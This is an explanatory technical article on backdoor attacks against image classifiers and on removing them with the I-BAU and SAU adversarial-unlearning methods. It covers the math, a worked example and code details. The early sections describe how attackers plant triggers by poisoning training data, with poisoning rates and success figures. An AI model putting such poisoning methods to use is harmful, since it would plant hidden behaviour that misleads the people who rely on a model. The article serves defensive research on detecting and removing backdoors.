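# Removing backdoors from trained models by min-max adversarial unlearning: I-BAU and shared adversarial unlearning

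## What is a backdoor, and what counts as removing one?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. For example, a model that classifies photographs of road signs may recognise stop signs reliably but label one as a speed limit sign when it carries a yellow sticker chosen by the attacker. People who download trained models, or pay someone else to train them, have no simple way to check for backdoors.

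Some defences try to remove the backdoor from a trained model. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU), and *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (SAU). Both methods search for changes to the input that mislead the model, then train the model to resist them. Whether they succeed depends on what the attacker did, what the defender knows, and how success is measured.

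### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given an image, it computes a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one. Training adjusts the weights to lower the value of a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. A common loss function is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1.

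Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The algorithm moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size, and repeats this with a fresh batch of examples.

Training doesn't check that the labels are correct. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) exploited this with an attack that later work still uses as its standard test. The attacker copies a random share of the training images and puts a small mark on each copy, such as a white square in one corner. The attacker then gives every copy the same chosen label, whatever the picture shows, and adds the copies to the training set. Training runs as usual. The mark is the one thing the mislabelled copies have in common, so gradient descent can lower the loss on them by making the network sensitive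 to it. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded to the mark and apparently to little else.

Across 90 versions of the attack on the digit network, one for each pair of true digit and false label, the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of marked images. Its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tests such a model on clean images will see nothing wrong.

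The same held for a road-sign detector poisoned with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. It labelled 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network trained without poisoned data. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

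They also retrained the last layers of a poisoned American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. This left part of the backdoor in place. Accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, while the accuracy of a network retrained from a clean American one fell only from 72.7% to 70.2% with the trigger.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a few images to the training set, without controlling the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an insider who knows neither the model nor the rest of the data and can only add a few pictures. In a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images, 57 pictures with a pair of purple sunglasses pasted on were enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. Researchers testing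 defences usually poison a much larger share of the training set. Wei and colleagues poison 10% by default, and Zeng and colleagues 20% in their main experiments.

### Triggers and targets

The BadNets square is a fixed pattern, the same on every image. So is the trigger in the Blended attack of Chen and colleagues, which mixes a whole picture k, for instance a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the input x:

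x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

A small α hides the cartoon, while a large one makes the attack more reliable. The attacker can therefore poison the training data with a faint blend and attack with a stronger one later. Wei and colleagues test with α = 0.2, which is visible. A third fixed pattern, the low-frequency or "smooth" trigger, is a perturbation with its fine-grained detail removed, which makes it harder to spot.

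Zeng and colleagues represent a trigger as a fixed quantity δ added to every image. This is an approximation for the square and the cartoon. The square replaces the pixels beneath it, so the change it makes depends on their original values. Blending in the cartoon dims the original image as well as adding to it.

Other attacks vary the trigger from image to image instead of using a fixed pattern. In Nguyen and Tran's *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a second network, the generator, generates a separate trigger for each image. Because the generator may otherwise produce the same pattern for every image, its training includes a penalty for triggers that are too similar. Each trigger almost always works on its own image but has no effect on others. The sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA) also varies the trigger, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images,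 to embed it in each image.

WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the image rather than an added pattern. The effect is like printing the image on rubber and stretching it slightly. How much the pixel values change depends on the picture, and the change can be large at sharp edges.

In all these attacks, a person who looked through the training set might notice that some labels are wrong. Clean-label attacks avoid this by leaving the labels unchanged. SIG, the example in later tests, adds a faint sinusoidal wave to images that already belong to the target class, and the model learns to associate the wave with that class. Because the attacker can poison only images of the target class, at most a tenth of the training set can be poisoned on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten equal classes.

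Attacks also differ in the classes they target. Most tests use one trigger and one target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model label each image of class i as class i + 1. The model must first recognise the true class, so its attack success rate cannot be much higher than its ordinary accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 test of Zeng and colleagues, the attack success rate was 85.02% and the ordinary accuracy was 86.38%. They also built a model with seven triggers, each targeting a different one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Having so many target classes causes difficulty for any defence that looks for one or two suspicious classes among many normal ones.

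### Small changes and adversarial examples

A norm measures the size of a change to an image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Two changes with similar L2 norms can have very different L∞ norms. For example, in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, turning a black patch of 3 by 3 pixels white changes 27 values by 1 each, which gives an L2 norm of 5.2 and an L∞ norm of 1. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 5.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.1. A defence that searches all changes up to a given size therefore covers different triggers depending on the norm it uses.

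An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the model misclassify it. Networks trained without a backdoor have this weakness too. To find such a change, one holds the weights fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the pixels to increase the loss, while keeping the norm of the change within a bound. The search usually produces a separate change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single change that misleads the model on many images, which is close to what a fixed trigger does.

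Gu and colleagues compared adversarial examples to bugs in an untampered model, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor deliberately. For a poisoned model, however, an image with a small enough trigger is also an adversarial example, and both I-BAU and SAU rely on this overlap.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender receives a poisoned model and a small clean set, and knows neither the trigger nor the target class. The clean set is too small to train a good model from scratch. Zeng and colleagues give the defender 5,000 images in most tests and as few as 100 in the hardest. Wei and colleagues give 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10.

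Earlier defences that start from much the same position serve as comparisons in the experiments:

- Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class, flags any class whose trigger is abnormal in size, and trains the model to ignore that trigger; if it flags nothing, it returns the model unchanged.
- TABOR works in the same way, with a different measure of the reconstructed trigger that is meant to reduce false alarms.
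- Fine-pruning removes neurons according to how active they are, then trains the remaining network on clean data to recover its accuracy.
- Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model to act as a teacher and trains the poisoned model to imitate the teacher's internal attention patterns.
- Adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons that react most strongly to small harmful changes in the weights.

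### Measuring removal

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the attacker's target class. Recovered accuracy (R-ACC) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to their true class. Wei and colleagues use the same abbreviation but call the measure "robust accuracy". They exclude images whose true class is the target class from ASR and R-ACC, because assigning those images to the target class is also correct.

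A real defender can measure only ACC. Measuring ASR or R-ACC requires the trigger, which researchers have because they planted the backdoor themselves.

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines two of the measures:

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in ACC) + 1] / 2

If a defence lowers ASR from 98% to 5% and ACC from 92% to 89%, the drops are 0.93 and 0.03, and DER is (0.93 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.95. A defence that leaves the model unchanged scores 0.5, or 50%. The formula gives a one-point drop in ACC the same weight as a one-point drop in ASR, which few owners of a working system would accept without thinking about it. The formula also omits R-ACC.

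Zeng and colleagues count a defence as failed if ASR stays above 20%. When they compare methods, they treat an ASR near random guessing as good enough, which means 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For CIFAR-10 this is generous if ASR leaves out images that already belong to the target class. A model with no backdoor and 83% accuracy gets 17% of images wrong, and if it spreads those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns only about 2% of images to each. A model with an ASR of 10% could therefore still have a weak backdoor.

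An ASR near zero does not establish that the model has recovered. Wei and colleagues ran fine-pruning against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with many more classes. ASR fell from 99.49% to 3.94%, ACC fell only from 56.78% to 53.84%, and DER was 96.3%, close to perfect. But R-ACC was only 2.38%, so nearly 94% of the triggered images had moved from the attacker's class to some other wrong class. The trigger now rarely produces the attacker's chosen label, but an attacker who only wants the model to fail can still use it. Gu and colleagues counted causing such failures as a backdoor attack too, and trained sign detectors to give a random wrong label whenever the trigger appeared.

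R-ACC is a more demanding test than ASR. A triggered image that gets its true label cannot also get the target label, so an R-ACC of 85% guarantees an ASR of at most 15%, but a low ASR does not guarantee a high R-ACC. An R-ACC somewhat below ACC does not prove that a backdoor remains, because a sticker or cartoon hides part of the image and may cause even an unpoisoned model to misclassify it. In *BadNets*, the unpoisoned sign detector's accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% on average when the yellow square was present. The fair benchmark for R-ACC is therefore an unpoisoned model's accuracy on the same triggered images.

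Zeng and colleagues define their goal in these stricter terms, as a model that gives the same answer with or without the trigger, but their main tables report only ACC and ASR. They also plot the model's internal features before and after repair. After repair, poisoned images move back among images of their true class, which is encouraging, but the plot doesn't measure how often the model classifies them correctly. Wei and colleagues report R-ACC alongside ASR in their main comparisons, for I-BAU as well as for their own method.

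## Why treat backdoor removal as a min-max problem?

A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping the correct labels, and fine-tuning the model until it ignored the trigger. I-BAU and SAU are for defenders who don't know the trigger, so they have to alternate between searching for perturbations that mislead the model and training it to classify the perturbed images correctly. The problem is called min-max because the training minimises the loss and the search maximises it.

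### The I-BAU objective

Zeng and colleagues look for the weights θ* that solve

θ* = arg min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ C} H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The xᵢ are the n images of the clean set, the yᵢ are their correct labels, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The same perturbation δ is added to every image, and its norm is at most C. H is the average loss on these perturbed images. The inner loop holds θ fixed and searches for the δ that maximizes H. The outer loop adjusts θ to reduce that maximum.

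In the experiments, C is 10 in the L2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is nearly twice the norm of a white 3 by 3 patch, and enough to raise every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.18.

A defender who minimizes the worst-case loss doesn't have to identify the trigger. If the trigger is one of the changes in the perturbation set, the loss it causes can't exceed the maximum. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the worst average loss is 0.07, no δ in the set can make the model misclassify more than about a tenth of the clean set. Since δ = 0 is also in the set, the same bound applies to the unmodified images. This assumes that the inner loop finds the true maximum, which no practical search can guarantee for a neural network.

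An attacker wants a low loss on the target class. The defender doesn't know that class, so the inner loop raises the loss on the correct label instead. This avoids a separate search for each class and also works for all-to-all attacks, which have no single target. But the search may settle on a δ unrelated to the backdoor, because models without a backdoor are also vulnerable to universal perturbations. In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues found one that cut the accuracy of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 9.2% without changing any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

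Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so one image can dominate the average. Suppose one δ lowers the probability of the true class to one in a billion on image A and leaves it at 0.9 on image B. The losses are 20.7 and 0.1, which average 10.4. Another δ lowers the probability to 0.2 on both images and fools the model each time, but its average loss is only 1.6. The maximisation selects the first δ, although a backdoor trigger behaves like the second. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss on each image. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) do the same in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, with a cap of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Zeng and colleagues do not cap the loss in their objective.

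Random changes would take far less computation than searching for worst-case ones, but they protect less. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, training CIFAR-10 models from scratch on data poisoned with the Blended trigger. Training with random noise gave a clean accuracy of 86.92% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 56.86%. Training on worst-case changes gave almost the same accuracy, 87.17%, but an ASR of 4.56%.

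### One change for all images, or one for each

Ordinary adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, solves a similar problem:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ C} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The maximum is now inside the sum, so each image gets its own worst change δᵢ. Zeng and colleagues use a single δ because a fixed trigger has to work on any image the attacker adds it to.

Mummadi and colleagues proved how the two problems relate. For the same weights and the same perturbation set, provided the set contains the zero change,

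loss without a perturbation ≤ worst loss from one universal perturbation ≤ worst loss from separate perturbations

where each loss is an average over the data. The left inequality holds because the search may always choose δ = 0. The right one holds because it may always choose the same δᵢ for every image. A model that resists separate perturbations therefore resists universal ones too, but it has to meet a stricter requirement than the defence needs.

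Training against a separate perturbation for each image is stricter than training against one universal perturbation, and it lowers accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network each way, neither with a backdoor, and attacked both with universal perturbations. The network trained on separate perturbations had 86.1% accuracy under attack and 87.25% on clean images, compared with 91.8% and 93.50% for the network trained on a universal one.

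Three years before I-BAU, Shafahi and colleagues proposed the same min-max objective as a defence against universal perturbations. In I-BAU, Zeng and colleagues used it to repair a poisoned model with a small clean set, and computed the update differently. Mummadi and colleagues computed one perturbation for each small group of images, rather than one per image or one for all images. They called this "shared adversarial training", but in SAU "shared" describes an adversarial example that misleads two models in the same way.

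Wei and colleagues criticize I-BAU for using a single δ, which poorly describes attacks that vary the trigger from image to image. SAU goes back to a separate perturbation for each input.

### Solving the two problems separately

Neural Cleanse and similar defences also search for a trigger and then repair the model. Zeng and colleagues call them a special case of their min-max problem that solves the inner and outer problems separately. The overall structure does fit that description, but I-BAU, unlike Neural Cleanse, does not target a chosen class or test for abnormal triggers in its inner loop.

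More importantly, the first repair changes the weights, which may also change the most harmful δ. A defence that reconstructs its trigger only once can't respond to that change. If the reconstruction was poor, much of the backdoor remains. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) applied Neural Cleanse to a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger was a complex watermark, and the ASR fell only from 99.7% to 39.3%.

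An obvious remedy is to alternate between finding a universal perturbation and fine-tuning the model on images that carry it. Zeng and colleagues tried this with a search method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The method goes through the images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation δ doesn't change the model's answer, the method computes the smallest extra change that would do so for that image, adds it to δ, and shrinks δ back to the norm bound if necessary.

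Over 20 runs against the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely between runs and fell slowly and unevenly within a run. Under the same conditions, I-BAU reduced the ASR quickly, often in a single outer step, and ended with slightly higher clean accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for the instability. First, in the search for δ, changes computed for individual images may cancel when added together, instead of combining into one change that fools the model on all of them. Shafahi and colleagues had already pointed out that this search method isn't guaranteed to converge. The second reason, which Zeng and colleagues consider more important, is how the simple method updates the weights. It treats δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Danskin's theorem justifies this only if δ is the exact maximum, which the search rarely finds.

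The 20 runs can't separate these explanations, because I-BAU changes both parts at once. It finds δ by gradient ascent on the average loss, and it adds a correction to the gradient for the weights. A fairer control would keep the better search and leave out the correction. Shafahi and colleagues did something close to this. They trained the network that kept 91.8% accuracy by alternating single gradient steps on the weights and on δ, with no correction. Their result suggests that the poor search accounts for at least part of the trouble, although they trained from scratch on clean data, which is easier than repairing a poisoned model.

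### What adversarial training does to backdoors

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to backdoors, although one might expect it to prevent them because a small trigger is also an adversarial perturbation. They trained networks from scratch, with and without adversarial training, on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). They used a weak clean-label attack that put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images.

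| Dataset | ASR, standard training | ASR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The effect also appeared with less poisoned data and with smaller triggers. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set was poisoned, the ASR rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel sticker and the original 5% poisoning rate, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Training with a certified defence, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, also raised the ASR.

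Weng and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fine detail that a small perturbation can alter, so it relies more on large, stable features, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. This doesn't account for a trigger that only removed the blue from a patch of pixels, which they don't regard as a stable feature. Adversarial training also raised that trigger's success rate, from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10.

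The NeurIPS meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), which summarises the referees' views, supports a narrower claim, that robust models use different features and therefore pick up triggers more readily when the labels are consistent with the images. This reading seems safer. In a clean-label attack, a network can classify the poisoned images correctly without using the sticker, so the ASR can rise when adversarial training makes the ordinary features less useful. With wrongly labelled images, the ASR can rise much less, because standard training already brings it near 100%.

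These results don't show that I-BAU or SAU would strengthen a backdoor. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, every image with a sticker had the target label, and the perturbations were too small to erase the sticker, so training reinforced the association. I-BAU and SAU fine-tune on clean images with correct labels, which don't reinforce it. Weng and colleagues even found that Neural Cleanse worked better after adversarial training. With the complex watermark on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse cut the ASR from 92.7% to 1.2%. This result isn't quite comparable with the earlier 39.3%, because that model had learned from wrongly labelled images and this one from a clean-label attack.

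Gao and colleagues then showed that the result depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training. They poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10 with a clean-label version of BadNets and, like Weng and colleagues, limited how much training could change each pixel value. The ASR rose with the limit and was still 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their values, brought the ASR to nearly zero with clean accuracy of about 85%, probably because moving the pixels breaks up the patch. Against the Blended trigger, which covers the whole image, a limit of 4/255 on pixel values was enough, but spatial training failed.

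Because a defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, but average clean accuracy also fell sharply, from 94.41% to 81.60%. Heavy poisoning also limits the protection. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, report that spatial training no longer stopped BadNets when the attacker mislabelled 10% of the training set.

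Later evidence is mixed. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies, including one by Weng and colleagues, as finding that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes an attack called Grond whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, so adversarial training should work well against it. On CIFAR-10, with three network architectures, adversarial training made the models much more accurate on freshly computed adversarial examples but did not lower the ASR. For a trigger that works on nearly every image, this can happen only if the trigger is larger than the perturbations used in training or the search fails to find it. Either problem would also defeat I-BAU.

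In the test closest to the defender's task, Wei and colleagues took a model already poisoned on Tiny ImageNet and tried to repair it by ordinary adversarial training. At one point, the share of images vulnerable to some adversarial perturbation was 96.41 percentage points higher than the share on which the trigger worked, so the trigger must have worked on less than 4% of images while perturbations still fooled the model on more than 96%. A model can evidently lose most of its backdoor without becoming robust in general. But the attack success rate fluctuated during training and clean accuracy dropped significantly, which Wei and colleagues attribute to training on many adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor.

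## How does I-BAU update the model, step by step?

I-BAU repairs a poisoned model in rounds. Each round searches for a perturbation δ by ordinary gradient ascent, then updates the weights θ. The weight update uses an unusual gradient that accounts for how δ would change if θ changed. Zeng and colleagues call it the implicit hypergradient.

### The algorithm

The defender supplies the poisoned model, the clean set, the norm bound C and two step sizes, α for the search and β for the weights. Each round then runs as follows:

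1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take one ascent step, δ ← δ + α∇₁H(δ, θ), where ∇₁H is the gradient of the average loss H with respect to δ.
3. If δ is now larger than the norm bound, shrink it: δ ← δ × min(1, C/‖δ‖).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken T ascent steps.
5. Compute the hypergradient ∇ψ̃ at the resulting δ.
6. Update the weights, θ ← θ − β∇ψ̃.

After K rounds the algorithm returns the weights.

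In step 2, the gradient is the average of the gradients for the individual images. Conflicting changes still cancel, as in the search method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but the average gradient points in the direction in which the average loss rises fastest.

Step 3 keeps the direction of δ and reduces its length. If δ has an L2 norm of 12.5 and C is 10, the algorithm multiplies every pixel change by 0.8. For the L∞ norm, it would clip each pixel change to between −C and C. Zeng and colleagues use C = 10, which is large enough to include, for example, the watermark trigger in their tests, whose L2 norm is 8.739. They advise defenders to choose a large bound so that the search covers more triggers.

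Because δ returns to zero at the start of each round, every search begins afresh against the current weights.

The algorithm has no test for when to stop. Zeng and colleagues found one round enough for most attacks with a single target class, but they ran 100 rounds for their main results on the GTSRB traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, where unlearning lowers clean accuracy, they reported I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective competing defence. This makes the comparison fairer, but a defender using only I-BAU has no such reference point and must choose the number of rounds, K, from clean accuracy alone.

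### Deriving the hypergradient

Let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the search returns for a model with weights θ, and let ψ(θ) = H(δ(θ), θ) be the loss it causes. Changing the weights affects ψ in two ways. It changes how much harm the present δ does, and it changes which δ the search returns. The chain rule adds the two effects:

∇ψ(θ) = ∇₂H(δ, θ) + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ ∇₁H(δ, θ)

The first term, the direct gradient, is the gradient of H with respect to the weights, treating δ as a constant. Ordinary training on the perturbed images would use this gradient alone. The second term, the indirect gradient, is the product of ∇₁H, which is easy to compute, and the response Jacobian ∇δ(θ), which is hard to compute. The Jacobian has a row for every pixel value of δ and a column for every weight, and each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes with that weight.

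The implicit function theorem gives a formula for this matrix without differentiating through the search. Suppose the search has reached a stationary point, where ∇₁H(δ(θ), θ) = 0. If δ(θ) remains stationary as the weights change slightly, the left side stays at zero, so its derivative with respect to θ is also zero:

∇₁²H · ∇δ(θ) + ∇²₁₂H = 0

Here ∇₁²H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to δ. The mixed matrix ∇²₁₂H describes how ∇₁H changes with the weights. Solving for the response Jacobian gives

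∇δ(θ) = −(∇₁²H)⁻¹ ∇²₁₂H

This step requires the Hessian to be invertible. If it is, the theorem guarantees that a smooth δ(θ) exists near the stationary point. *Enhancing Hypergradients Estimation*, which studies this kind of gradient in general, imposes the same condition. The formula is exact if the search has reached the exact solution.

Substituting it into the chain rule gives the implicit hypergradient:

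∇ψ̃(θ) = ∇₂H − (∇²₁₂H)ᵀ (∇₁²H)⁻¹ ∇₁H

At an exact stationary point, ∇₁H is zero, so the indirect term vanishes. The term contributes only when the search has stopped early, and the formula for the response Jacobian is then approximate. Zeng and colleagues still use the formula, arguing by analogy that second-order optimisation methods tolerate an inaccurate Hessian.

Newton's method gives a more direct reason. A Newton step from δ puts the estimated stationary point at δ + s, where s = −(∇₁²H)⁻¹∇₁H. Moving δ by s changes the direct gradient by about (∇²₁₂H)ᵀs, which is the indirect term. The implicit hypergradient therefore estimates what the direct gradient would be if the search had finished. The estimate is good if H is nearly quadratic between δ and a nearby maximum. If H curves upwards in some direction at δ, the Newton step may lead to a minimum or a saddle point instead.

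### A worked example

Suppose a model has one weight θ, its input has one pixel with perturbation δ, and H = θδ − δ²/2. For a fixed θ, H is largest at δ = θ, where it equals θ²/2. The gradient of this maximum with respect to θ is θ, so at θ = 1 the exact gradient is 1.

Now suppose that the search takes only one ascent step of size 0.5. At δ = 0 the gradient ∇₁H = θ − δ is 1, so the search stops at δ = 0.5, halfway to the maximum. At this point:

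- The direct gradient is ∇₂H = δ = 0.5.
- The gradient with respect to the perturbation is ∇₁H = θ − δ = 0.5.
- The Hessian is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the response Jacobian is −(−1)⁻¹ × 1 = 1.
- The indirect gradient is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The implicit hypergradient is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the exact value. With β = 0.1, the update moves the weight from 1 to 0.9, while the direct gradient alone would move it to 0.95.

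One could also differentiate through the search itself. The single step returned δ = 0.5θ, so δ changes at a rate of 0.5 as θ changes, and the chain rule gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This is the correct gradient of the loss reached by the one-step search, but not of the true maximum. Differentiating through the search also uses more memory, because it requires a record of every search step, while the implicit formula needs only the final δ.

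The implicit formula is exact in this example because H is quadratic. It also assumes that δ is unconstrained. With a norm bound of C = 0.5, the maximum would be at δ = 0.5 and would stay there if θ changed slightly. The correct gradient would be the direct gradient, 0.5, but the implicit formula would still give 1. The same mismatch can occur in I-BAU whenever the search ends on the norm bound, because the formula has no term for the bound.

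### Solving without the Hessian

For a CIFAR-10 image, δ has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the Hessian has about 9.4 million entries. The mixed matrix is much larger, with about 36 billion entries for ResNet-18, a network with 11,689,512 weights that Zeng and colleagues also tested. I-BAU needs only the matrices' combined effect on one vector, ∇₁H, which an iterative solver can approximate without building either matrix.

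The fixed-point solver starts from a single ascent step, written as a map:

Φ(δ, θ) = δ + α∇₁H(δ, θ)

At a stationary point the map returns δ unchanged, hence the name. Let ∂₁Φ and ∂₂Φ be the matrices of its derivatives with respect to δ and θ. The solver sets a vector v to zero and repeats

v ← (∂₁Φ)ᵀv + ∇₁H

After the last repetition, it computes the hypergradient as ∇₂H + (∂₂Φ)ᵀv.

The solver applies the inverse of the Hessian without computing it. Since ∂₁Φ = I + α∇₁²H, where I is the identity matrix, v satisfies −α∇₁²H v = ∇₁H if it stops changing, so v = −(α∇₁²H)⁻¹∇₁H. Since ∂₂Φ = α∇²₁₂H, multiplying v by (∂₂Φ)ᵀ cancels α and gives the indirect term.

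I-BAU doesn't need the matrix ∂₁Φ either. For a constant vector v, the product v · Φ(δ, θ) is a single number, and its gradient with respect to δ is (∂₁Φ)ᵀv. Deep-learning software computes this gradient by reverse-mode automatic differentiation, as it does in ordinary training. Each repetition therefore takes roughly as much computation as a few training steps on the same images.

In the worked example with α = 0.5, both ∂₁Φ and ∂₂Φ are 0.5. The solver then proceeds as follows:

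| Solver steps | v | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.984 |

Zeng and colleagues use five solver steps. In this example, five steps recover nearly all of the indirect term, but the fraction recovered depends on α and the curvature of H. In a direction where the second derivative of H is −c, k steps recover a fraction 1 − (1 − αc)ᵏ of the indirect term. Zeng and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.1 for the inner loop. With α = 0.1, five steps in the same example recover only 41% of the indirect term, and the hypergradient is 0.705. In a much flatter direction, with c = 0.01, they recover about 0.5%.

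Five steps may thus correct the gradient only in sharply curved directions. This helps in one way, because inverting the Hessian exactly would greatly amplify any error in the flat directions. In directions of upward curvature, however, each step multiplies the previous v by a factor greater than 1, so v grows without limit as steps are added. It also grows without limit, with alternating signs, if αc exceeds 2.

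Zeng and colleagues mention the conjugate gradient method as an alternative. It solves −∇₁²H q = ∇₁H for q, again using only products of the Hessian with a vector, and the hypergradient is then ∇₂H + (∇²₁₂H)ᵀq. It computes the best length for each step, rather than using a fixed step size, and chooses directions that don't undo earlier progress. The worked example has only one direction, so the method gives the exact answer in one step. Standard conjugate gradient requires H to curve downwards in every direction at δ, which a neural network's loss may not do.

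### The released code

Zeng and colleagues' released code uses a solver by Grazzi, in *hypergrad.py*, which they adapted from a general package for computing hypergradients. The file contains the fixed-point method but not conjugate gradients. The solver starts with v = 0 and stops early if successive values of v differ by less than 10⁻¹⁰, which is unlikely within five steps. It then stores the hypergradient where the software normally keeps an ordinary gradient, so any standard optimiser can update the weights.

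The choice of optimiser affects what the correction does. Step 6 is plain gradient descent, so doubling the gradient doubles the change in the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Its first update moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, up or down depending on the gradient's sign. In the worked example, Adam would make the same first update with a gradient of 0.5 as with a gradient of 1. With many weights, the indirect term can change that first update only where it reverses the sign of a weight's gradient.

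In the algorithm, the search and the weight update share one loss, H. Grazzi's function accepts a map for the inner problem and a separate loss for the outer one, so a programmer can make the two differ, for example by penalising large perturbations in the search. If the search in the worked example maximises H − δ²/2, the exact maximum is at δ = θ/2 = 0.5, and the response Jacobian is 0.5. With H still as the outer loss, the correct hypergradient is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The indirect term no longer vanishes when the search is exact, because the δ that maximises the penalised loss doesn't maximise H.

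The outer loop adds δ to every clean image, so the weight update never uses the unmodified images directly. A programmer could also add δ to only part of each batch, which would put more weight on clean accuracy and less on resistance to δ. Both loops use the correct labels. The search for δ could use the model's own predictions instead, but this would make a difference only on images that the model already misclassifies.

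Zeng and colleagues' network has a batch-normalisation layer after each convolution, which rescales the convolution's outputs. In training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, while in evaluation mode it uses averages stored during earlier training. If every image in the batch carries the same δ, subtracting the batch mean in training mode can remove part of its effect, so the same perturbation may do different amounts of harm in the two modes. Grazzi's function doesn't select a mode, so the mode depends on the program that calls it.

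The network also uses dropout, which switches off random units during training. By default, Grazzi's function evaluates the map once and reuses it for every solver step, so the same units stay off throughout. With an optional setting, it evaluates the map again at each step.

Anyone implementing the method from the paper alone has to check the signs. The first version, from October 2021, has a plus sign before the indirect term in its algorithm listing, although the derivation gives a minus. With the plus sign, the hypergradient in the worked example would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the weight would not move. The appendix also defines Φ as an ascent step but gives the derivatives of a descent step. The descent map in Grazzi's code subtracts the gradient, so the programmer must supply a loss that falls as the perturbation becomes more harmful, such as −H.

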